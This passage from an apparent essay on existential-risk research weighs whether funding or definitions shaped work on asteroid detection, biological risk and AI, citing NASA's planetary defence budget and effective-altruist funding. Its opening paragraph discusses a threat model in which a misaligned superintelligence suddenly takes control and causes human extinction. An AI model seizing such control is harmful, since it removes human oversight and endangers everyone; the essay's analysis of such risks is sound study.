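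Chin's map is weakest on sudden loss of control, the danger about which the original warning was strongest. It is the only one of the six risks whose listed consequence is human extinction, and Chin had to take its steps from a work of fiction. Chin explains that people who worry about this danger usually argue that disaster is the default result of building a misaligned superintelligence, and concentrate on not building one. On that view, the details of the final attack hardly matter, much as a person can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. This is a fair reply to anyone who asks for every step, but regulators still need to know when development has become dangerous, and Chin gives no probabilities that would help them decide.

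### Money, attention or concepts?

Definitions may have made little difference in any of these cases, and researchers may simply have done what somebody was willing to fund. The two asteroid searches are good evidence for this explanation. NASA pursued both, and both had exact targets, but it has found about 95 percent of the large asteroids and fewer than half of the smaller ones. This is partly because the smaller ones are fainter and far more numerous, and partly because of money. A shortage of funds delayed NEO Surveyor's launch from 2026 to 2028, and the revised plan raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

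Public concern was not enough either. Six in ten Americans think that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, according to a survey cited by the NASA Office of Inspector General. Yet in May 2025 one full-time civil servant ran NASA's planetary defence office, with one contractor to help. In 2014, two years before NASA set up the office with wider duties, a single official ran its asteroid programme.

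Money has also shaped what researchers in the field study. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe effective altruism as a substantial source of funds and researchers. They think the field still concentrates, perhaps too much, on AI and biotechnology, and trace this to its transhumanist founders, who feared these technologies but also wanted to develop them. If the definition alone had set priorities, there would probably be more work on permanent tyranny, which the concept has included from the beginning.

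But the money is hard to separate from the concept, because many donors gave after accepting an argument about the long-term future. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, was already supporting the Johns Hopkins center when the center proposed its definition of biological risks in 2017. The idea of existential risk may therefore have helped mainly by leading rich people to fund research that health ministries and farm agencies had neglected. That would be a real achievement, but it is different from guiding how researchers used the money.

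The asteroid case also shows why the wording of a goal matters, even when funding determines how fast the work goes. NASA's inspector general could report how far the agency had missed its target because Congress had set a size, a percentage and a date. Congress responded in 2022 by directing NASA to prioritize the new telescope and to report every year until it has found 90 percent. If the law had only told NASA to reduce existential risk from space, the agency could have pointed to the large asteroids it had already found and said it was doing well.
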